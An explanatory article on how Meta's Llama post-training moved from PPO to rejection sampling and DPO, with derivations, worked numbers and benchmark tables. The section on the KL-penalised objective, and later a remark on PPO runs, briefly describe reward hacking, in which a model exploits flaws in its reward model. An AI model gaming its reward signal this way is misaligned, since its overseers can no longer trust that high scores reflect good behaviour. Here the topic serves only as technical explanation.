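# Meta's shift from PPO to rejection sampling and DPO in Llama 3 post-training

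## What are rejection sampling, PPO and DPO?

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta trains and releases for others to download and adapt. Each model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and becomes an assistant only through later training, called post-training. In 2023, Meta post-trained its Llama 2-Chat models with rejection sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its July 2024 paper on the Llama 3.1 models describes a loop of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Meta therefore kept rejection sampling and replaced PPO with DPO, but it did so in stages. According to its announcement, the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, used both PPO and DPO.

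PPO and DPO use the same kind of human judgement and have the same mathematical objective. The main difference in method is that only PPO requires the model to generate new responses during training.

### Learning from comparisons

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. SFT teaches a model to follow instructions, but *The Post-Training Frontier*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Sharma, lists several limits. Written responses are expensive, and people do not always write the best ones. A request for a story has no single right answer to copy. The SFT loss also penalizes every wrong token equally, so it penalizes a model no more for calling a fantasy series a musical than for calling it an adventure series.

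*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, notes that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Sharma explains that people are asked to compare two responses rather than score them out of ten because one person's 4.1 is another's 6.6. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

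Annotators cannot judge every response the model produces during training, so developers train a reward model on the pairs to do it for them. As *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes, the reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a different output layer, which returns a single number for a whole response instead of predicting the next token.

To get from comparisons to numbers, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and puts the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

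$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, this gives the pairwise ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

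If the reward model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if the rejected one does. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

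Reward models predict human preferences only roughly. Touvron and colleagues tested their helpfulness reward model on pairs of responses held back from training, and it picked the one annotators preferred 63.2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 80.7 per cent when annotators had called one response significantly better, but 54.7 per cent, not far above chance, when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

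### The shared objective

Given a reward model, the obvious plan is to train the language model to produce whatever scores highest. The trouble is that a strong enough optimiser will find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this reward hacking. The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

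Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that usually comes straight from SFT. The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages their log-ratios, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A log-ratio of +2 means that the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the response.

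The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a log-ratio of +2 loses 0.2 points of reward, so the shift is worthwhile only if the response's reward exceeds that of the alternatives by more than 0.2. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. They also say it preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Touvron and colleagues add that it made training more stable.

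Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise the objective as it stands, because text consists of discrete tokens and the reward cannot be differentiated through the sampling step back to the model's weights. PPO handles this with reinforcement learning, while DPO uses algebra to rewrite the objective in a form that gradient descent can optimise.

### One step of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which OpenAI researchers designed for general reinforcement learning problems and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, the model is the policy, each token it generates is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far.

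1. Generate. The training code draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy produces a response to each.

2. Score. The reward model gives each finished response a number. From this the code subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reference model, which builds the KL penalty into the reward itself.

3. Estimate the advantage. A raw score says little about whether a response was good by the policy's own standards: 1.5 points is a fine result on a hard prompt and a poor one on an easy prompt. A further network, the value model, therefore predicts at every token how much reward the response will end up with. The advantage measures how much better things turned out than predicted.

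4. Update. The code raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits.

The estimate in step 3 starts from the quantity

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

in which $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$, $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the prediction stands at 0.5 before a token and at 0.8 after it, with no discount and no immediate reward. Then $\delta_t$ is +0.3, and the token looks like a good choice. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method, adds up these differences from the current token onwards and gives distant ones less weight. The aim is to cut noise. With only a single score at the end of several hundred tokens, the policy would otherwise get a very blurred signal about which of them helped.

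The limits in step 4 are PPO's own contribution. Generating text is slow, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the batch no longer comes from the model being trained. Schulman and colleagues report that reusing data naively often leads to destructively large updates. PPO tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the batch was generated, through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, and maximises the average of

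$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.12, so there is no incentive to push further. If its advantage is negative, the incentive runs out at 0.08. The limit works in one direction only: when earlier updates have moved a probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient can still pull the token back.

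Schulman and colleagues showed how much the clip matters by training with and without it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty they tried instead averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39, which is worse than acting at random. These were tiny networks learning to walk and swim, so the figures do not carry over to language models, but the clip exists to prevent this same failure. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation, needing little computation, to a trust region, which is a hard limit on how much one update may change the policy.

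The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. The clip compares the policy with its own state a few gradient steps earlier, which changes with every new batch, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference model. The KL penalty is there because a policy could stay within the clip range in every round and still drift far from the reference model over a few hundred rounds.

PPO for language models thus involves four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Training updates only the policy and the value model. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) call the pipeline resource-intensive because all four must be in memory at once while the policy keeps generating new responses. If all four are the same size, their weights alone take four times as much memory as the policy's. Sharma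 adds that results can be sensitive to the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling uses the same reward model but is much simpler than PPO. For each prompt, the model generates $K$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers keep the best one. They then fine-tune the model on the chosen responses as they would on human-written ones in SFT. This method uses no value model or clipping. Its training loss also has no KL penalty, although the training targets are at least text that the model could already produce.

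If $K$ is 4 and the scores are 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8, rejection sampling keeps the response that scored 1.1 as a training example and discards the other three. Only the order matters, so badly scaled scores do no harm if they rank the responses correctly. But the method makes no use of how bad the rejected responses were. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen response and never directly lowers that of the −0.4 response, whereas PPO would lower the probability of any response that fell short of the value model's prediction.

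The gain depends on the spread among the samples. Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and median reward among up to 100 samples per prompt. The highest reward rose with the number of samples while the median stayed flat, and they read the widening gap as the potential benefit of training on the best response. The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. If the temperature is too low, the $K$ responses are nearly identical. For a model that had already been through some of this training, Touvron and colleagues found that the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples.

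A developer can also skip the fine-tuning and instead generate many responses to each user query and pick the best. Rafailov and colleagues found this to be a strong baseline, with gains levelling off at about 128 samples on their dialogue task, but judged it computationally impractical because every query needs that many generations. Fine-tuning on the best responses moves the extra computation into training, where the developer does it once.

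Touvron and colleagues compare rejection sampling with PPO in terms of breadth and depth. Rejection sampling is broader because it samples $K$ responses to a prompt, while PPO generates one. PPO is deeper because the policy that generates the sample at each step already includes the update from the previous step. Over a long run, PPO can therefore reach responses that the original model would almost never have produced, while a round of rejection sampling can only select from what the model already produces. The difference is smaller if the developers repeat rejection sampling with the newly fine-tuned model, as Touvron and colleagues note about their own iterated version.

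### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the observation that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution that one can write down. For a single prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses from the policy $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log w(x,y)\big]$$

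where $w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and $w$, except that $w$ does not sum to one over all responses and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y w(x,y)$, repairs that and leaves behind a term, $-\log Z(x)$, on which the policy has no influence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible policy is

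$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if a prompt had only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy would give the better one a probability of 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.88 at $\beta = 0.5$.

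Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that the model could conceivably give. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so that any reward function can be read off from its own optimal policy, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and in the subtraction it cancels:

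$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This holds in the two-response example at $\beta = 1$. The log-ratios are $\log(0.73/0.5)$ and $\log(0.27/0.5)$, and their difference is 1, the same as the difference in reward.

What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where the optimal one stands and, as with the reward model, to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

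$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

where $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of a response.

The DPO loss is the reward model's ranking loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

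Training begins with the policy identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training, with $\beta = 0.1$ (the default in the original paper), the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.47. Treated as a reward model, the policy implies a 62 per cent probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response. The change per token is small. In a response of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 means that each token is about 1 per cent more likely on average.

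Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start of training. Developers have to guard against this weakness.

DPO needs much less computing power than PPO. It uses only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model, and because the pairs are fixed, one can compute the reference model's probabilities before training begins. In *Lecture 6* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes DPO as combining reward model training and optimisation against that model in one supervised-style loss. A DPO pipeline can still use a reward model, in place of a person, to decide which response in a pair is better. In the earlier example with four samples, one could pair the response that scored 1.1 with the one that scored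 −0.4 and train on both.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be written in terms of a policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. But the derivation shows that DPO matches the original objective only at the optimum, and real training uses a finite set of pairs and stops short of that point. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 study from Meta's research division, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues point out that no theorem connects a fall in the DPO loss with a rise in expected reward. PPO optimises the reward directly, though its estimates of the reward signal are noisier. Lambert also notes that in DPO the dataset and the chosen $\beta$ fix in advance how far the policy should end up from the reference model, while a reinforcement learning run applies its penalty to fresh samples and can adjust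 the penalty's strength during training.

### On-policy, semi-online and offline training

PPO trains on responses the policy has just generated, while DPO, as first proposed, trains on a dataset collected beforehand. Many comparisons of the two therefore change both the loss and the source of the data. Lanchantin and colleagues separate these factors with $s$, the number of updates the policy receives before the copy that generates the responses is synced with it.

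With $s = 1$, every response comes from the current policy, and training is on-policy (or online). With $s$ infinite, the generating copy never changes, so all the responses could be generated before training starts, and training is offline. Anything in between is semi-online. They tried values of 5, 10 and 100. A larger $s$ lets many machines generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update to the weights.

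PPO works only within a narrow range of $s$. The probability ratio in its objective corrects for slightly stale samples, and the clip limits the harm they do, but developers usually make only a few updates before refreshing the generator. The DPO loss doesn't depend on where the responses came from, so DPO can run at any value of $s$, and even on pairs that another model wrote. But when the pairs came from an unfamiliar model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses so that the reference model would assign them a reasonable probability. A common compromise is iterative DPO, in which developers train on a full set of pairs, generate a new set with the resulting model, and repeat.

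DPO's results can depend heavily on how often the model that generates its training responses is refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant with the same DPO loss at different refresh rates and measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its responses to those of a fixed baseline, correcting for length. The win rate was 27.3 per cent before this training, 53.2 per cent after offline DPO, 81.6 per cent when the generator was refreshed every ten updates, and 83.1 per cent with fully online training. Refreshing every ten updates therefore gave nearly all of online training's gain over offline DPO, at least on open-ended requests with one reward model supplying the preferences.

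Wang and colleagues class rejection sampling as offline, which is true within a round because the model generates all its responses before fine-tuning starts. But each new round samples from the newly trained model, so repeating the cycle every few weeks is semi-online training with a very large $s$.

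## What did Meta change between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and when?

Meta moved from PPO to DPO over three post-training recipes, which it described between July 2023 and July 2024.

| | Llama 2-Chat | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2023 | 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 |
| Sizes released (billions of parameters) | 7, 13, 70 | 8, 70 | 8, 70, 405 |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
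| PPO | Late versions only | Yes, by Meta's account | Tried, not in the final recipe |
| DPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rounds | Five versions | Not published | Six |

### Llama 2-Chat, July 2023

Touvron and colleagues started with SFT on 27,540 annotator-written examples and found that tens of thousands were enough. When they compared 180 of the human answers with samples from the fine-tuned model, the samples were often just as good. They concluded that annotators could spend more of their time comparing answers, and collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. They used these to train five successive versions of the model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, although most of these versions involved no PPO.

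Until RLHF-V4, Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling. After that, they applied PPO to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled from the result again. They therefore used PPO in at most two of the five versions. Only the 70-billion-parameter (70B) model generated samples for rejection sampling. They trained the smaller models on its responses, which passed on some of its ability.

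Up to RLHF-V3, Meta trained each version only on samples from the one before it. Quality kept rising overall, but RLHF-V3 was worse than its predecessors at composing rhyming lines in poems. Touvron and colleagues responded by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. They report a considerable improvement but give no figures, and they don't identify what caused the decline. Part of the cause is probably that each version started again from the base model, so it kept a skill only if the new training samples showed it. If rhyme added little to a poem's reward score, few rhyming poems would have reached the next training set.

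Each PPO iteration began with 512 new responses. Meta split these into mini-batches of 64 and took one gradient step on each, so the policy was updated eight times before it generated more responses. The clip threshold was 0.2, and the learning rate was a constant $10^{-6}$. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 70B model and the unreleased 34B model.

The reward came from two reward models, one for helpfulness ($R_h$) and one for safety ($R_s$), which Touvron and colleagues combined with a simple rule:

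$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe responses. Meta then whitened the combined scores (shifted and rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) to make training more stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. The penalty was light on that scale. With $\beta$ at 0.005, a response that scored one standard deviation above average could reach a log-ratio of 200 before the penalty cancelled its advantage. The low learning rate and short runs probably did much to keep the policy near its starting point.

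Each run lasted between 200 and 400 iterations, and the team used held-out prompts to help decide when to stop. An iteration of the 70B model took about 330 seconds on average, so a run at that size took between 18 and 37 hours. The team had split the model's weights across many machines, which works well for gradient steps but at first slowed generation about twentyfold. They reduced the slowdown by assembling the weights on each machine once before generation and freeing the memory afterwards.

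It is hard to tell how much PPO improved Llama 2-Chat. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat already beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3, when Meta had used only rejection sampling. Those reward models may be biased towards a model trained to score well on them, so Touvron and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. By its judgements, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60 per cent of the time.

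### Llama 3, April 2024

The first Llama 3 assistants had 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Introducing Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) said it post-trained them with a combination of SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO, and that PPO and DPO together had greatly improved their reasoning and coding. According to Meta, a model can sometimes produce the right chain of reasoning for a hard reasoning question but be unable to select it, and training on preference rankings teaches it to do so.

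If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, preference training can make the successful kind of attempt more common without adding new mathematical knowledge. This explanation fits PPO and DPO equally well, and rejection sampling to some extent, since all three favour the better responses among those the model can already produce. It therefore gives no reason to think that PPO did something DPO could not. Meta did not publish scores with and without each method, or say in what order it had applied them.

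Hugging Face, which hosts the models for download, repeats the list of four methods in its launch post, *Welcome Llama 3*. It also says it does not know the exact details of the training mix, so the post does not independently confirm that Meta used PPO.

### When did PPO drop out?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), released in July, instead describes a relatively simple procedure of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. It mentions PPO only as an alternative that the team "explored" and rejected because it required more compute and performed worse than DPO. Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1 likewise describes several rounds, each of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO.

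The April and July accounts can both be true, because they cover different models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta states that all the results are for Llama 3.1, which it calls "Llama 3" for brevity, and that the post-training procedure is the one for the 405B model unless otherwise noted. That model was still unfinished in April. Meta probably used PPO for the 8B and 70B assistants released in April and left it out of the final recipe for the July models.

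The difference between the April and July models is easy to miss because they share a name. The overview table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also includes the April models, so readers may apply the July recipe to them. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, does this. It says that the whole family from Llama 3 to 3.3 uses DPO and that Meta only explored PPO.

Alternatively, the April announcement may have listed every method Meta tried during development, and PPO may have contributed little or nothing to the released weights. This fits less well with Meta's claim that PPO and DPO had improved Llama 3's reasoning and coding, but that claim comes from a launch announcement, and Meta never published a technical report for the April models alone. Meta also didn't say whether both model sizes went through PPO.

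The model cards, the technical summaries that accompany each download, do not settle the question. In the cards for Llama 3 70B Instruct and *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta describes the tuned models in the same words, as the product of SFT and RLHF, and does not mention PPO or DPO. Meta evidently uses "RLHF" more broadly than writers who reserve it for methods such as PPO, since it applied the term to the early Llama 2-Chat versions and again to Llama 3.1. The term's appearance on the April Llama 3 card is therefore no evidence of PPO.

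The published accounts are 96 days apart, but Meta may have made the decision earlier. In April its largest model was still in training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators were working with a multilingual version of the model before pre-training finished, so work on the July recipe may well have overlapped with the April release. Some of the Llama 3.1 preference data may also have come from models trained with PPO. Meta collected preference pairs from several models at once, which could have different "alignment recipes", and did not say whether any of them had been trained with PPO.

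One might hope to measure the effect of the change by comparing the two releases. Meta lists their scores side by side on the Llama 3.1 card:

| Test | 8B, Llama 3 | 8B, Llama 3.1 | 70B, Llama 3 | 70B, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 29.1 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 60.4 | 72.6 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
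| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.6 | 30.4 | 39.5 | 46.7 |

Most scores rose, some by a lot. The pre-trained models were nearly level on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge: both 8B models scored 66.7, and the 70B models scored 79.5 and 79.3. This suggests that post-training contributed to the gains, although the card has no pre-trained scores for mathematics or code. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dropping PPO, because Meta changed much more than the algorithm. The April card mentions more than 10 million human-annotated examples in the fine-tuning data, and the July card mentions more than 25 million synthetic ones. Meta also extended the models' context window (the amount of text they can process at once) from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and added support for more languages.

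### One prompt through a Llama 3.1 round

Suppose that, in the fourth round, an annotator asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list, with an explanation for a beginner. Two different models each respond. The annotator picks the better response and rates it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. For some prompts, the annotator then edits the chosen response or prompts the model to revise it, which gives three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected.

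For Llama 3.1, Meta trained both the reward model and DPO only on pairs with one of the top two preference ratings, and discarded pairs whose responses were too similar. The Llama 2 reward model's difficulty with weak preferences suggests why this makes sense. Touvron and colleagues measured 67.5 per cent accuracy on pairs rated "better", which the later cut-off would keep, and 60.9 per cent on pairs rated "slightly better", which it would exclude. A preference loss trains the model to favour the chosen response even when the choice was nearly arbitrary. However, excluding weak preferences gives the model few examples of fine distinctions.

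**The reward model.** Each round uses all the preference data collected so far to train a reward model, starting from the pre-trained checkpoint. The loss is the pairwise ranking loss without an extra that Llama 2 had. Touvron and colleagues had subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap, larger for stronger preferences:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

When the gap is 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports that it removed the margin term because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

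In **rejection sampling**, the annotator's prompt goes to a chat model again, this time for between 10 and 30 responses. The model is usually the best checkpoint from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill. For a coding prompt like this one, Meta used a separate code expert, made by continuing pre-training on another trillion tokens, mostly code, and then post-training it. The reward model scores the responses, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 about 2.0. Tripling the computation therefore raises the expected best score by only about half a standard deviation, which helps explain why Meta did not generate hundreds of responses.

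In later rounds, Meta also gave the sampling model hidden instructions about tone, style or format. For code, these led to more comments and more informative variable names. Sampling speed more than doubled with the help of PagedAttention, a memory-management technique that lets all the responses to a prompt share one stored copy of the model's computations on that prompt.

A high reward score does not guarantee that code works, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 give each coding response one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only those with both points. At first this made benchmark results worse, because the filter disproportionately removed the hardest prompts. Meta solved the problem by revising the responses to those prompts until they passed. It cleaned the rest of the data with rules and classifiers, for example by limiting stock apologies and removing near-duplicates.

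In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, Meta adds the surviving response to a large mix of other examples and fine-tunes the pre-trained model on that mix. The 405B model trained for 8,500 to 9,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, with the loss applied only to the responses. By number of examples, the helpfulness mix was 53 per cent general English, 21 per cent reasoning and tool use, 15 per cent code, 8 per cent exam-like questions and 3 per cent multilingual, plus a little long-context data. Models wrote most of this mix, so, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges, "supervised" fine-tuning at Meta no longer meant mainly imitating people.

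Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained model in every round, so the fourth-round assistant builds on the third-round assistant's data rather than its weights. A better third-round model produces better candidates for rejection sampling in round four. However, Meta found that training the 405B model on its own generated code did not help and could even make it worse, although the 8B and 70B models improved when they trained on data from a larger model. To get past this, Meta ran the generated programs and their tests, fed any errors back to the model, and kept only the dialogues that ended in passing code. About 20 per cent of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them.

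**DPO.** Meta then trained the fine-tuned model on preference pairs, including the annotator's original pair if it was rated highly enough. It used mainly the newest batches, with $\beta$ at 0.1, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and two changes to the loss that made training more stable. A single prompt, such as the Python one, can be used twice in a round, with its rejection-sampled response in the SFT data and the two responses the annotator compared in the DPO data.

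**Averaging.** At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta averaged the weights of models trained with different data or hyperparameters. Meta then gave the new models to annotators, who wrote harder prompts aimed at the remaining weaknesses, and began the next round. There were six rounds.

### How fresh data makes up for offline training

The DPO loss only adjusts the probabilities of responses in its dataset, so the mistakes it can correct depend on where those responses came from. In early rounds, Meta noticed that its data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks. If annotators marked such responses down and the model had stopped producing them by the fifth round, the old pairs would still lower the probability of those responses but would contain nothing about the model's current mistakes. PPO avoids this problem by training on recent responses, which were never more than eight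 gradient steps old in the Llama 2-Chat runs.

Meta gets part of the same benefit by collecting new pairs in each round from the best recent models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta says the data then "conforms better" to the distribution of the policy being trained. The SFT stage should also help, because it first trains the new policy on responses generated by the previous round's models.

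The reward model also needs fresh data. Touvron and colleagues warned that its accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model starts producing unfamiliar kinds of responses, so they collected new comparisons before each new version. In Llama 3.1, though, the reward model trained on both old and new comparisons, while DPO used mainly new ones. This division is sensible because a reward model has to score any response it is given, including bad kinds that have become rare, whereas DPO needs to change what the policy does now.

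Lanchantin and colleagues tested periodically refreshing the model that generates training responses, using mathematics problems as well as open-ended requests and again starting from the 8B Llama 3.1 assistant. On Math500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 47.4 per cent to 53.7 per cent with offline DPO and to 58.9 per cent when they refreshed the generating model every 100 updates. Fully online training did no better. So for problems with checkable answers, training responses can be up to 100 updates old without measurably reducing accuracy.

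Meta's refreshes were much further apart than that. It has not published the number of DPO steps per round, but six rounds across all of post-training is closer to offline training than to any of the semi-online settings in that experiment. The result makes it plausible that Meta's rounds recovered some of the on-policy advantage, but doesn't show how much. Within a round, the policy also drifts away from its fixed preference pairs as DPO proceeds, and any new fault it develops can't be corrected until the next batch of annotations.

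Fresh preference data may not fully explain why repeated DPO works. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments and identified a key factor in the advantage of iterative methods: their use of a separate preference model. An offline method that trained such a model and then distilled its judgements into the policy performed about as well as iterative DPO in 42 per cent less training time. Meta's loop also has a separate reward model, but uses it mainly to choose responses for SFT, while people ranked the preference pairs that Meta describes. If Zhang is right, some of the gain from Meta's rounds may have come from rejection sampling rather than newer DPO data.

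A PPO run can exploit a flaw in the reward model for hundreds of iterations before anyone looks at the results. By contrast, people in Meta's loop ranked responses from the latest models in every round, so they had a chance to mark down any that the reward model had wrongly scored highly.

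## What reasons did Meta give for preferring DPO to PPO?

Meta explained its choice in two sentences of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It described more complex reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale, and reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. A member of the post-training team later added that the simpler loop was reproducible and let separate groups work in parallel. Most of these reasons are plausible, but Meta published no results from its PPO runs.

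### The two passages in Meta's paper

The first sentence comes from the introduction, where Meta names three levers for building good models: data, scale and managing complexity. To manage complexity, Meta says, it made design choices that would help it scale up the development process. It used a standard dense Transformer instead of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, because it wanted training to be as stable as possible. It also chose SFT, rejection sampling and DPO over more complex reinforcement learning. "Harder to scale" therefore seems to refer to the work of a large team as well as to hardware. Meta's claim is a general one about a class of algorithms, and Meta doesn't tie it to an experiment of its own.

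A preference for simplicity can't fully explain the change. Meta's April announcement already included "optimize for simplicity" in its philosophy for the entire Llama 3 project, and Meta was then using PPO and DPO together. One difference in July was model size, because that release added the 405B model. This fits the second passage, where Meta limits its claim about compute to "large-scale models".

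In the second passage, Meta reports that it tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO and found that DPO required less compute and performed better. The only benchmark Meta names there is IFEval, which consists of about 500 prompts containing instructions that a short program can check. For example, a prompt might ask for a product description of at least 300 words that mentions the battery twice and contains no commas. No person or model judges the response, so a dull or inaccurate description can still pass.

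The finished 405B model scored 88.6 on IFEval, but Meta gives no score for a PPO version. With 500 prompts and a score of around 85 per cent, the test has a sampling error of about 3 points in either direction, so a lead of a point or two would be weak evidence that DPO was better.

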